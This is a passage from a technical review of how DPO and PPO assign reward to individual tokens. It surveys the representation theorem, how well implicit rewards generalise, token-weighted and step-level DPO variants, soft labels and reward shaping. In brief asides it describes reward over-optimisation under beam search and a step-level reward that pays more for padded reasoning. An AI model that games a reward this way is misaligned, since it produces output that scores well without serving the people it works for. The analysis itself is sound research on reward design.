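| right figure after "exactly" | 2 | 1 | 0.57 |
| wrong figure after "exactly" | 0 | −1 | −1.43 |
| "roughly" | 0 | 1 | −0.24 |
| either figure after "roughly" | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both schemes have the same best policy, and so the same log ratios. That policy writes "exactly" 61% of the time and follows it with the right figure 88% of the time. The log ratios match neither of the designer's columns. They divide the same totals, minus the prompt's value of 1.24, in a third way, and they place the penalty on the incorrect figure under both schemes.

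### What the representation theorem covers

Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent any dense reward up to potential-based shaping, provided the reward's total over each response sets the preference probabilities through the Bradley-Terry model. For any such token reward, any reference policy and any positive $\beta$, there is a policy whose log ratios to the reference policy, scaled by $\beta$, differ from the reward only by potential-based shaping. These scaled log ratios therefore give the same preference probabilities and the same best policy as the reward.

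The theorem assumes that both responses start from the same prompt and run to the end-of-text token. If a length limit cut one response off, its sum of log ratios would still contain the value of the unfinished text, and nothing in the other response would cancel it. The theorem also assumes that a response's reward is the sum of its token rewards. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) repeats the derivation and states this assumption explicitly. Any reward for a text response can meet it, because the whole reward can be placed on the last token.

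The first section gave a brief reason why redistribution is potential-based shaping, and the same algebra proves it. Let $r$ and $r'$ be two token rewards that give every complete response the same total, and define

$$\Phi(s_t) = \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \big[r'(s_i, y_i) - r(s_i, y_i)\big].$$

This is the running difference between the two rewards up to the text $s_t$. Only one sequence of tokens leads to a given text, so each text has exactly one value of $\Phi$. Adding a token changes $\Phi$ by $r'(s_t,y_t) - r(s_t,y_t)$, which means that

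$$r'(s_t, y_t) = r(s_t, y_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t).$$

At the end of a response $\Phi$ is zero, because the totals are equal, so the best policy doesn't change.

The proof relies on the fact that each prefix of a text contains all the earlier tokens, so there is only one way to reach it. A robot in a maze can reach the same square by two routes, and if one route gives its reward early and the other late, no potential defined on squares can account for the difference. The proof doesn't cover schemes that reward an early token based on later ones, but the best policy stays the same under them, because the KL-regularised objective depends on the rewards only through their expected total.

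*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) constructs a redistribution like this from an ordinary reward model. It scores the text after every token and rewards each token with the change in score. In the paper's example, the reward model gives 0.8 to an answer to the question of whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse. The usual method assigns all 0.8 to the end-of-text token, whereas RED assigns the largest share to the opening "Yes". The token rewards add up to the final score minus the score of the prompt alone. The prompt's score is the same for every answer, so subtracting it doesn't affect the best policy.

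So DPO's inability to detect redistribution of reward does no harm at the optimum. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that no amount of preference data can separate two rewards that imply the same preferences over whole trajectories, but that this ambiguity is harmless if both rewards lead to the same result in the intended use. Their formal setting has a discount below 1, unlike most language-model training, but this principle doesn't depend on the discount. Redistribution is harmless by this standard, but rescaling isn't with hard labels, as in the previous section's mathematics example, and the theorem doesn't restore the missing reward sizes.

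### Evidence from summaries and search

To test whether a trained model assigns credit sensibly, Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on human preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, the writer had asked for a salary of 38,000 to 45,000 dollars and been offered 38,000. The researchers took a correct summary and introduced two errors, changing the offer to 250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. They then computed the implicit reward of each token. Both errors stood out in the implicit rewards, while the rewards of the other tokens barely changed, even between the two errors. Two more examples, with an invented "busted knee" and an invented "iPhone", gave the same result.

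These are three hand-edited summaries, with no count of how often the method misses an error or flags a correct word. The researchers call the result qualitative. *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a contrary example. On a task that involves rearranging numbers, its modified loss gives more reward than standard DPO to the decisive words "descending order". This comparison uses a single pair, chosen to illustrate the paper's own method.

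Yang and colleagues provide a larger, though indirect, test. They train a small model with DPO and use its log ratios to score every token in a preference dataset. They then train a second model, up to 16.8 times larger, on only 30% of the tokens, choosing the highest-scoring ones in winning responses and the lowest-scoring ones in losing responses. The method beat its competitors on three benchmarks, which suggests that the token scores aren't mostly noise. However, their loss also drops the reference policy and averages over tokens, so the comparison with DPO doesn't show how much the choice of tokens helped.

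The theory also applies to search methods that explore several continuations of a text and keep those with the highest sum of reward so far and estimated future value. Substituting the log-ratio formula into that sum cancels the values and leaves the text's log-probability under the best policy, plus a constant. Searching for probable text under a DPO model should therefore work like searching for high-reward text.

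Rafailov and colleagues tested this with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial responses (the beams) at each step. GPT-4 compared the model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the ones people had preferred. Five beams raised the win rate by 10–15% over ordinary generation for models with three values of $\beta$. With more than five beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, even though GPT-4 tends to favour length. The researchers interpret this as over-optimisation of an imperfect learned reward. For a 6-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, two beams similarly helped and larger numbers hurt.

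This result fits the theory but is a weak test of the token rewards, because beam search might improve any decent summariser by avoiding unlikely words, even if the model hadn't learned which tokens deserve credit.

### Representing a reward and learning it

The theorem proves that a suitable policy exists, but not that training on a finite set of pairs will find it, even if the model is flexible enough to represent it. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that the training data determine how close the learned token rewards come to the true ones.

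If training fixed the total reward for every possible response, those totals would determine the token values, as in the two-token example, because next-token probabilities must add up to one after every piece of text. But a real dataset fixes almost none of these totals. In the earlier example of a rejected 60-token summary with one false figure, training might lower the summary's implicit reward to −6. All 6 points could fall on the false figure, or each token could lose 0.1. DPO's loss on this pair is the same in both cases, although only the first teaches the model something it can use in other summaries.

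The rest of the dataset favours the first solution, because updates to tokens common to winning and losing responses largely cancel across it, as the previous section noted. DPO therefore assigns credit within a response by generalising across pairs. A reward model trained on the same pairs has the same problem, but PPO then samples new responses and scores them. If the policy writes the same opening twice, once with a true figure and once with a false one, the difference in score comes from the point where the two texts diverge. Offline DPO gets such a comparison only if the dataset contains it.

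*Se-DPO* (2026) tracked token credit during training. The ranking of tokens by the size of their implicit reward moved steadily closer to the final ranking, as it must when the last checkpoint is the reference. But the top 20% of tokens at earlier checkpoints overlapped only partly with the top 20% at the end. In a separate run, where the method learned explicit token weights, the overlap between early and final top tokens was 33.6%. Which tokens count as decisive therefore depends on when training stops, and the theorem does not cover this because it applies only to the optimum.

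Reading token rewards off a model is also difficult because the long tail of very improbable tokens distorts raw log-probability differences, as *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds. For example, if training raises a token's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, the log ratio is 6.9, even though neither model is likely to generate that token.

### How well implicit rewards generalise

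Token credit depends on how well DPO's implicit reward generalises to text outside the training pairs. Researchers have mostly tested this on whole responses, by comparing the implicit reward with an explicit reward model of the kind PPO uses. Both are trained from the same language model on the same pairs, then used to predict which of two new responses is better.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, ran an early systematic comparison of implicit and explicit reward models, using three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two performed about equally, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of experiments. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of experiments, and the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and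 7% lower at worst. Lin and colleagues also used each reward to label fresh responses from a 2-billion-parameter model for two further rounds of DPO. The model's win rate against GPT-4, corrected for length, rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with explicit labels and to 11.1% with implicit ones.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* An explicit reward model computes its score from the network's representation of the whole response. Responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so raising the score of one tends to raise the score of the other. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, and raising the probability of one token leaves less for the others.

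In their simplest case, each response is one token and the internal representations are frozen, so training can adjust only the weights that turn a representation into logits. Suppose "yes" beats "no" in every training pair. A DPO step changes the weights for "yes" and "no" but not those for "sure" and "never". The probabilities of "sure" and "never" still change, because probabilities must sum to one, but by the same factor. Their implicit rewards therefore stay tied however long training lasts, and the model does no better than chance at ranking them. An explicit reward model can rank them correctly if the representation of "sure" is close to that of "yes".

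When responses are longer and all weights are trained, implicit reward models can rank responses in the wrong order rather than just tie them. Razin and colleagues trained four small models to prefer replies agreeing with a statement over replies disagreeing with it, using four handwritten replies of each kind. Both explicit and implicit reward models ranked the original replies perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the replies, the explicit models' accuracy stayed at 100%, while the implicit models' accuracy fell to about 2%.

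The same team then trained both kinds on realistic data, using six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
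| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The implicit reward generalises worst when the wording changes but the subject stays the same. It does better than the explicit reward when both are trained on chat and tested on mathematics and code, which Razin and colleagues leave to future work to explain. This result qualifies the 2024 finding that explicit reward models generalise better in almost every setting.

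A rival explanation is that DPO's task is harder, because its model must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find. The implicit model told correct routes from wrong ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, yet it never generated a correct route, so a model can learn to judge responses without learning to write them. The difficulty of writing could still explain why DPO-trained models sometimes perform worse than PPO-trained ones, which is a separate question from how accurately they rank responses.

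The paraphrase results are the most troubling for a designer, because a penalty on false figures is useful only if it also applies when the same falsehood is worded differently. But these experiments measured how fairly small models rank whole responses, so they don't directly show how well DPO assigns credit to tokens. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) comes closer to addressing that question. Citing earlier theoretical work, it reports that token rewards inferred from final outcomes fit the training data but often generalise poorly, and it adds that dividing one outcome among many tokens produces a noisy signal.

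*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) partly defends this view. It argues that the log ratio is a sound way to express a reward, but that training it only on whole responses leaves the division of reward among tokens arbitrary. Its remedy keeps the log ratio but changes the training target, so that the ratio estimates the value of each partial response. This is compatible with the representation theorem.

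## The view that offline losses can be changed to carry the reward

The original DPO loss doesn't take token-level rewards or the size of a reward difference as inputs, but a team can store a score with each sentence or response in a fixed dataset and write a loss that uses it. On this view, the limitation comes from the original DPO loss rather than from offline training in general. Some methods change how much each token or sentence counts, while others change the target margin between the two responses.

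### Giving tokens different weights

The obvious way to add token detail is to multiply each token's log ratio by a weight, so that a false figure counts for more than a comma. This breaks the cancellation on which DPO depends. In the previous section, the changes in optimal value along a response cancelled until only the value of the prompt was left. Take a two-token response, with optimal values $V_1$ and $V_2$ before its first and second tokens. With weights $a_1$ and $a_2$ on the tokens, the changes add up to

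$$a_1(V_2 - V_1) + a_2(0 - V_2) = -a_1 V_1 + (a_1 - a_2)V_2.$$

$V_2$ stays in the sum unless the weights are equal. It depends on the first token, so it differs between responses, and nobody can compute it for a real model.

Zhu and colleagues meet the same obstacle in deriving TGDPO. They start from PPO's objective with token rewards and replace it with an upper bound, a sum of separate problems with one token each. They then treat the text before each token as if it came from a fixed dataset, not from the policy in training, and multiply $\beta$ by a positive weight $f_t$. Each small problem has an exact solution like DPO's, which gives the token's reward as

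$$r_t = \beta f_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} + \beta f_t \log Z(s_t).$$

Adding up these rewards for each of two responses and taking the difference gives $\varphi + \delta$, where $\varphi$ is the weighted difference in log ratios and $\delta$ collects the normalisers. Zhu and colleagues drop $\delta$, arguing that it doesn't depend on the policy being trained and that the logistic function $\sigma$ always increases, so a policy that maximises $\sigma(\varphi + \delta)$ also maximises $\sigma(\varphi)$.

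Dropping the constant $\delta$ from a pair's margin doesn't move the maximum for that pair alone, but it can for a loss averaged over many pairs. At the start of training $\varphi$ is zero, and the gradient weights each pair in proportion to $\sigma(-\delta)$, which is 0.5 when $\delta = 0$ and about 0.05 when $\delta = 3$. Dropping $\delta$ removes this tenfold difference, which matters because the pairs share the model's parameters and can push them in different directions. Zhu and colleagues also use the argument that a constant doesn't move the maximum to add the fixed margin of SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference policy. But the same argument implies that no constant added to a pair's margin could ever matter, including one based on the reward difference. The TGDPO loss is better seen as a sensible heuristic than as a consequence of the KL-regularised objective.

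The final loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TGDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \sum_{t \in y_w} (1 + \alpha \hat r_t)\, h_t \;-\; \beta \sum_{t \in y_l} (1 - \alpha \hat r_t)\, h_t\Big)\Big],$$

where $h_t$ is the token's log ratio to the reference policy, $\hat r_t$ is a token reward from some other source, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly that reward counts. In the rejected 60-token summary from the earlier section, suppose that the false figure has a token reward of −1 and every other token has 0. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the coefficient for the false figure starts at −0.075, while the other tokens still get −0.05. The false figure loses probability faster, but the correct figures and the commas go down with it.

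Zhu and colleagues also claim that a bad token inside a winning response will gradually become less likely, because its weight is below 1. But the weight is still positive, so the loss keeps raising that token's probability, only more slowly. The weights also work differently in training than in the derivation, where a larger weight is a larger $\beta$ and keeps the best policy closer to the reference at that token. In training, a larger weight means a larger gradient step, which moves the policy further away.

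The method nevertheless did well in their tests. Each model wrote five responses to each prompt from a public collection, and one of two reward models, PairRM or ArmoRM, picked the best and worst. The table gives win rates in per cent against GPT-4 models, as judged by a language model.

| Model and scorer | AlpacaEval 2, DPO / TGDPO | Arena-Hard, DPO / TGDPO | MT-Bench, DPO / TGDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
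| Llama 3 8B, PairRM | 41.7 / 43.9 | 30.4 / 34.3 | 37.5 / 41.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, ArmoRM | 40.8 / 42.5 | 36.2 / 40.5 | 46.3 / 45.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, ArmoRM | 29.6 / 35.8 | 23.2 / 25.4 | 29.4 / 36.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, ArmoRM | 40.8 / 43.0 | 26.4 / 30.7 | 43.1 / 46.9 |

TGDPO scored higher in eleven of the twelve comparisons. Zhu and colleagues searched over settings for every method, so the DPO baseline isn't obviously weak.

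It is less clear that the token rewards caused the gains. When they came from a weaker DPO model, which scored 34.8% on AlpacaEval 2 instead of 41.7%, TGDPO's score fell only from 43.9% to 42.8%. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as robustness, but it could also mean that the particular token rewards matter little. A run with shuffled token rewards would help distinguish these explanations. On a model with only supervised fine-tuning, the source of the rewards seemed to matter a great deal, since TGDPO reached 12.8% with token rewards from DPO and 26.9% with those from SimPO. However, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ also differed between those two runs.

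A similar doubt applies to the TGDPO result on long training. When each method was trained until its loss stopped falling, DPO's score on AlpacaEval 2 fell to 30.7%, the model's score before training, while TGDPO's stayed at 43.9%. The tuned $\beta$ was 0.01 for DPO and 0.1 for TGDPO. If the long DPO run also used 0.01, the same shift in log-probability counted ten times as much towards TGDPO's margin, so TGDPO's loss could flatten before its policy had moved far.

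For a reward designer, the main gap in these experiments is that every token reward came from a model already trained with DPO or SimPO. They therefore test whether DPO can reuse its own division of credit among tokens. The loss could also use a hand-written token reward, but these experiments don't show that the trained policy would reflect it.

### Choosing sentences, tokens or steps

*2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to a designer's rubric by having GPT-4o score every sentence of every response for helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity. Each quality has a separate prompt so that one score doesn't influence another. The method then multiplies the log ratios of each sentence's tokens by a weighted sum of that sentence's five scores. A team that cares most about false figures could raise the weight on correctness.

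The method pairs the highest-scoring sentences of the winner with the same number of the lowest-scoring sentences of the loser, and applies a separate DPO-style loss to each pair. Comparing single sentences brings back the problem of uncancelled values, because the log ratios of a sentence in the middle of a response contain the change in optimal value across that sentence, and nothing in the other response cancels it.

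The gains over DPO were small. On Arena-Hard, Li and colleagues report 30.3% against DPO's 29.4% for Qwen2-7B, and 27.0% against 25.9% for Llama 3 8B, with margins of error of about ±2 points. On AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, Qwen2-7B scored 31.5% against 29.1% for DPO. The model had scored 30.7% before training, so most of that gap comes from DPO making it worse. A version that used only the helpfulness scores came within half a point of the full method on both benchmarks for both models, so the other four qualities added little here.

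Token selection is the extreme case of token weighting, in which each token has a weight of one or zero. In Yang and colleagues' SePO, a small DPO-trained model selects 30% of the tokens, and training uses only those. The idea came from 1,000 samples in which GPT-4 had assigned a reward to each token. In the winning responses, about 36% of the tokens held 80% of the reward. On Arena-Hard, LLaMA2-Chat-13B scored 15.5% with SePO and 13.5% with DPO, while Pythia-6.9B scored 10.9% with SePO and 10.2% with DPO.

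SePO did worse on mathematics and coding, where it beat all the other methods in only 40% of comparisons. On LLaMA2-Chat-13B, it scored 3.55 out of 10 in mathematics, compared with 4.1 for DPO. Yang and colleagues suspect that training on scattered tokens breaks up the chain of reasoning. SePO also depends on good token selection. When they trained the small scoring model on less than 40% of the data, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLLaMA performed worse after training on the selected tokens than it had before.

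For reasoning tasks, Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024) kept the steps whole. In *Step-DPO*, they take a failed attempt at a mathematics problem, find the first wrong step, keep the correct steps before it, and sample a replacement step that leads to the right answer. Each pair then holds two versions of a single step after the same text. Writing $s_{<k}$ for the shared steps and $s_k^w$ and $s_k^l$ for the good and bad versions of step $k$, the loss is

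$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_k^w \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_k^w \mid x, s_{<k})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_k^l \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_k^l \mid x, s_{<k})}\Big).$$

This is the ordinary DPO loss with the shared steps treated as part of the prompt. Because both versions continue the same text, the value at that point cancels. The value after each version's next step doesn't cancel, but here it belongs in the comparison, since a step is better if it leaves the model more likely to finish correctly. Lai and colleagues report that training on about 10,000 such pairs, with fewer than 500 updates, raised accuracy on the MATH benchmark by nearly three percentage points for models with more than 70 billion parameters. Qwen2-72B-Instruct reached 70.8%.

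Step-DPO gives the model a form of step-level reward by changing the preference pairs rather than the loss, which avoids the theoretical problems that token weights cause. However, a pair can only indicate that one step is better than another, not how much better it is.

### Training towards a reward difference

Reward sizes are easier to add to an offline loss, and the theory for them is stronger. For a pair of responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, let $h$ be the log ratio of $y_1$ minus that of $y_2$, and let $\Delta r$ be the reward of $y_1$ minus that of $y_2$. The losses in the table below differ in where they push the implicit reward gap, $\beta h$. In the two rows with hard labels, $y_1$ is the winner.

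| Loss | Formula for one pair | $\beta h$ at the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with a hard label | $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$ | Infinite |
| DPO with an offset $\delta$ | $-\log\sigma(\beta h - \delta)$ | Infinite |
| DPO with a soft label $p$ | $-p\log\sigma(\beta h) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta h)$ | $\Delta r$, if $p = \sigma(\Delta r)$ |
| Regression on the reward gap | $(\beta h - \Delta r)^2$ | $\Delta r$ |

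A soft label replaces the record that $y_1$ won with the probability $p$ that it wins. The derivative of the soft-label loss with respect to $\beta h$ is $\sigma(\beta h) - p$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(\beta h) = p$. If the team sets $p$ to $\sigma(\Delta r)$, using the true rewards, the minimum is at $\beta h = \Delta r$. Written out, this means

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} - r(x, y_1) \;=\; \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)} - r(x, y_2).$$

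Suppose that the pairs link every possible response to every other, directly or through a chain of pairs, and that the policy is flexible enough to fit them all. The quantity on each side is then the same for every response to the prompt. Solving for the policy gives $\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, which, once normalised, is exactly the KL-regularised optimum. Reaching it requires no sampling, and the margins stay finite.

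In the mathematics example with a formatting bonus $w$, hard labels were the same for every $w$ between 0 and 1. The soft labels do change:

| Pair | Hard label | Soft label, $w = 0.1$ | Soft label, $w = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| B (correct, well formatted) over A (correct, badly formatted) | 100% | 52.5% | 57.4% |
| A over C (wrong, well formatted) | 100% | 71.1% | 66.8% |
| B over C | 100% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

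Trained to convergence on all three pairs, a flexible policy would reach the KL-regularised optimum calculated earlier for each bonus.

The last row shows why coverage matters. B and C are both well formatted, so their rewards differ by 1 whatever the bonus is. If the team pairs only the best response with the worst, the soft labels do not depend on $w$, just as the hard labels did not. The loss then fixes the odds of B against C but does not constrain A. To pass on the size of a reward, a team has to include pairs that differ in the quality it is adjusting.

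No preference dataset covers every response, and a loss built only from differences between responses can't control the probability of those left out. Guo and colleagues call this likelihood underdetermination. If the log-probabilities of both recorded responses fall by the same amount, the DPO, soft-label and regression losses don't change, and the lost probability goes to responses that nobody has scored. Their remedy, PRO, treats all the unrecorded responses to a prompt as a single response whose probability is one minus the total for the recorded ones. It adds this response to the part of the loss that holds the policy near the reference. This limits the total probability that can move to unrecorded responses, but doesn't control which of them receive it.

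PRO also accepts numerical scores. Guo and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on the best response and one random other response to each prompt, once with only the ranking and once with the scores. Using the scores raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 43.8% to 45.9%, but lowered it on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, from 32.6% to 30.8%. Neither benchmark measures the reward that produced the scores, so the comparison can't show whether the model reached the balance that the scores describe.

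Regression reaches the same optimum as soft labels under the same conditions. Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) use regression offline in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, where $\Delta r$ comes from a separately trained reward model. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) use nearly the same loss in *REBEL*, but they measure the log ratios against the previous round's policy and draw new responses each round. REBEL in its usual form is therefore an online method. IPO is the special case in which every reward gap is one half.

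Soft labels and regression behave differently when rewards are far apart. Reward gaps of 6 and 8 correspond to soft labels of 99.75% and 99.97%. If the policy's gap is 6 and the target is 8, the gradient with respect to the gap has a magnitude of only about 0.002 for the soft-label loss, compared with 4 for the squared loss. Soft labels therefore convey small reward differences well but large ones poorly. Regression conveys both, but a few extreme scores can dominate training.

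### Offsets and a teacher's values

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024) make a smaller change in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*. They keep the hard label but require the winner to lead by a margin $\delta$ that grows with the difference between the two scores. They report that the method's advantage over DPO is largest when there are few preference pairs.

An offset doesn't stop the gap from growing, as the table of losses shows, but it does affect how large the gap is when training stops. The earlier calculation for a single pair, with $m = \beta h$ and $k$ as the learning rate times the number of steps, becomes

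$$m + e^{m-\delta} = e^{-\delta} + 2\beta^2 k.$$

At $\beta = 0.2$ and $k = 1{,}250$, plain DPO gave a margin of 4.6 regardless of the reward gap. With $\delta$ equal to the reward gap and $w = 0.1$, the margin is 4.67 for B over A, where the true gap is 0.1, and 5.45 for A over C, where it is 0.9. The margins differ by 0.78, close to the correct 0.8, but both are still about 4.6 too large and keep growing with further training. The offset therefore makes the margin larger where the reward gap is larger, but the overall size of the margins still depends on when training stops.

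The method that Kwon, Ko and colleagues (2025) present in *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* turns out to be an offset, although it appears to carry token detail. It trains a small student model to learn from a large teacher that has already had DPO training. Following *From r to Q*, they treat the teacher's logits as Q-values and compute a value $V_\phi(s)$ for the text so far after each token. They add the change in this value, scaled by $\alpha$, to the student's reward at every token. Since this is potential-based shaping, they conclude that it guides the student without changing the best policy.

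Over a whole response, however, the intermediate values cancel as before, and so does the value of the shared prompt. With the reference policy included, the loss for a pair is therefore

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta h - \alpha\big[V_\phi(\text{end of } y_w) - V_\phi(\text{end of } y_l)\big]\Big).$$

Shaping is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged only if the value at the end of a response is zero, and in that case the teacher drops out of the loss. The teacher can therefore affect the loss only through a non-zero final value, which breaks the guarantee. Kwon and colleagues argue in their proof that the leftover term depends on the start and end states and not on the actions. In text, however, the end state contains the whole response, so it depends on every token the model generated.

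In the paper's gradient formula, the teacher only shifts the margin, and every token in a response still gets the same coefficient. The paper illustrates the method with an answer about photosynthesis in which the value changes most at "sunlight", "chlorophyll" and "capture", but the student never receives those separate values.

It is also uncertain what the final value measures. Adding a constant to all the logits at one point in a text leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged but raises $V_\phi$ there by the same constant. DPO training depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't determine this constant. Kwon and colleagues found that their term ranked the preferred response above the rejected one for 26% of pairs in one test and 30% in another, compared with about 20% for log-probabilities. They count this in the method's favour, though all these figures are below the 50% expected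 from guessing.

Even so, a 1-billion-parameter student with an 8-billion-parameter teacher scored higher on MT-Bench than one trained with plain DPO, at 3.97 against 3.70 out of 10 on one dataset and 3.98 against 3.77 on another. Using other functions of the teacher's state gave scores from 3.45 to 3.90 on the first dataset, so the choice of final value seems to affect the result. Kwon and colleagues also re-ran the regression method of Fisch and colleagues, which scored 3.61 and 3.58, below plain DPO on both datasets.

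The baselines weaken these comparisons. Kwon and colleagues report trying six values each of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for their own method, but report no such search for the others. The main version of their loss also omits the reference policy, so it differs from DPO in a second way. In one set of results, DPO scores 0.6 on TruthfulQA while the other student models score between 28 and 30. DPO's score looks like a fault in the evaluation, and it accounts for most of DPO's low average in those results.

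### Scorers and fixed responses

Part of DPO's appeal is that a file of comparisons is enough. Most of these methods need something more:

| Method | What it needs besides ranked pairs |
|---|---|
| TGDPO | Token rewards, so far from an earlier DPO or SimPO run |
| 2D-DPO | Five scores for every sentence |
| SePO | A small DPO-trained model to score tokens |
| Step-DPO | A way to find the first wrong step, and new samples from that point |
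| Soft labels, offsets, regression | A numerical score, or a win probability, for the responses |
| Value-based distillation | A larger model that has already had DPO training |

The benefit of adding the reward to an offline loss depends on where the reward comes from. If the team already has a formula, such as one point for a correct answer plus a formatting bonus, it can score a stored dataset once and recompute the soft labels whenever it changes the bonus. This takes far less compute than another PPO run. If the scores have to come from a learned reward model, the team has to train and check that model, which DPO was meant to make unnecessary.

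Errors in a learned reward model also do more damage when the loss uses the size of the reward difference between two responses, not just which response is better. If the model overrates the better response by one point, a hard label is still correct, but regression trains the policy to fit the error. At $\beta = 0.2$, that extra point multiplies the odds of the better response over the worse one by about 148. For this reason, Fisch and colleagues propose a more cautious version of their method that trains against a family of reward models instead of one.

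Even with a different loss, the model still trains on old responses. Suppose the team with the financial summaries discovers a new kind of mistake, such as confusing millions with billions, and adds a penalty for it. If no stored summary contains that mistake, the penalty changes none of the scores, and every offline loss described here trains the same model with or without it. The team would have to collect new summaries, just as online versions of DPO collect new responses.

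## Whether spreading a reward over tokens helps PPO

PPO can use a token-level reward directly, while offline losses need extra components to do so. A team that wants to penalise a false figure where it appears only has to move the deduction from the last token to that one. Redistributing the reward this way doesn't change the best policy, but it may help PPO reach that policy with less data or get closer to it before training stops. Experiments have found large gains, no clear gain and worse results. They disagree partly because of the critic, since a good critic already provides much of the token-level feedback that a dense reward would.

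### Shaping as an addition to the critic

Suppose a team uses potential-based shaping with a potential $\Phi$ that is zero at the end of the response, and there is no discount. If $V'$ is the critic's forecast in the shaped run, the term $\delta_t$ in PPO's advantage formula becomes

$$\delta'_t = r_t + \big[V'(s_{t+1}) + \Phi(s_{t+1})\big] - \big[V'(s_t) + \Phi(s_t)\big].$$

Shaping a reward with $\Phi$ is equivalent to adding $\Phi$ to the critic's output. If the critic in a shaped run predicts $V'$, an unshaped run whose critic predicts $V' + \Phi$ has the same $\delta_t$ and therefore the same advantages. The critics' prediction errors also match, because shaping lowers the remaining reward by $\Phi(s_t)$, and $V'$ is lower than $V' + \Phi$ by the same amount. If both runs start from the same weights and use the same random numbers, they stay identical unless the code rescales rewards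 or clips the critic's updates.

With shaping, the critic only has to learn the difference between the true value and $\Phi$. If $\Phi$ is a good first guess, that difference is small and PPO gets useful advantage estimates early. If $\Phi$ is a bad guess, the critic has to correct it first. Once the critic is exact, $\Phi$ no longer affects the advantages.

For example, a 60-token summary has a false figure at token 20 and loses one point for it. The critic is new and predicts zero everywhere, and $\lambda = 0.95$. Ignoring all other rewards, the advantages are:

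| Token | Penalty at the end | Penalty at the false figure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.08 | −0.60 |
| 20 (false figure) | −0.13 | −1.00 |
| 40 | −0.36 | 0 |
| 60 | −1.00 | 0 |

When the penalty comes at the end and the critic is untrained, PPO penalises the final token most, even though the error came earlier. A trained critic corrects this without redistributing the penalty. If its forecast drops by one point right after the false figure, the advantages match those in the right-hand column.

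The advantages depend more on the critic when responses are longer, unless $\lambda$ is 1, when $\Phi$ affects only how noisy the advantages are. So redistribution should help most when responses are long and the critic is poor, for example because there is too little data to train it.

### Dense rewards that change the objective

Many dense rewards aren't redistributions of an outcome reward. Pan, Liang and Lin's survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), gives the objective that each kind of reward implies. The policy maximises the expected value of a single final score under an outcome reward, and the expected sum of the scores for all the reasoning steps under a step-level reward.

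These objectives can rank responses differently. Suppose a scorer rates each step's chance of being correct, and the reward is the sum of those ratings. A solution with four steps rated 0.9 gets 3.6, while the same solution padded to eight steps rated 0.8 gets 6.4, so padding raises the reward. Rewarding the change in score at each step avoids this, because the changes add up to the last score minus the first, however many steps there are.

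*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gave PPO a reward after each segment of a response, an early example of dense rewards for language models. It used separate reward models for different goals and, according to *DPO Meets PPO*, combined them linearly. The weights determine how a response with an irrelevant sentence ranks against one with a factual error. The method therefore changed both the total reward and when PPO received it, so comparing it with PPO on a single overall score can't show how much density contributed. Measuring that would require a comparison with PPO trained on the sum of the same weighted scores, given at the end of the response.

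### Using DPO's token rewards in PPO

*DPO Meets PPO*, published at the ICML conference in 2025, includes that kind of comparison. Its method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), first trains a DPO model on preference pairs and then uses its log ratios as token rewards for PPO. The reward at token $t$ is

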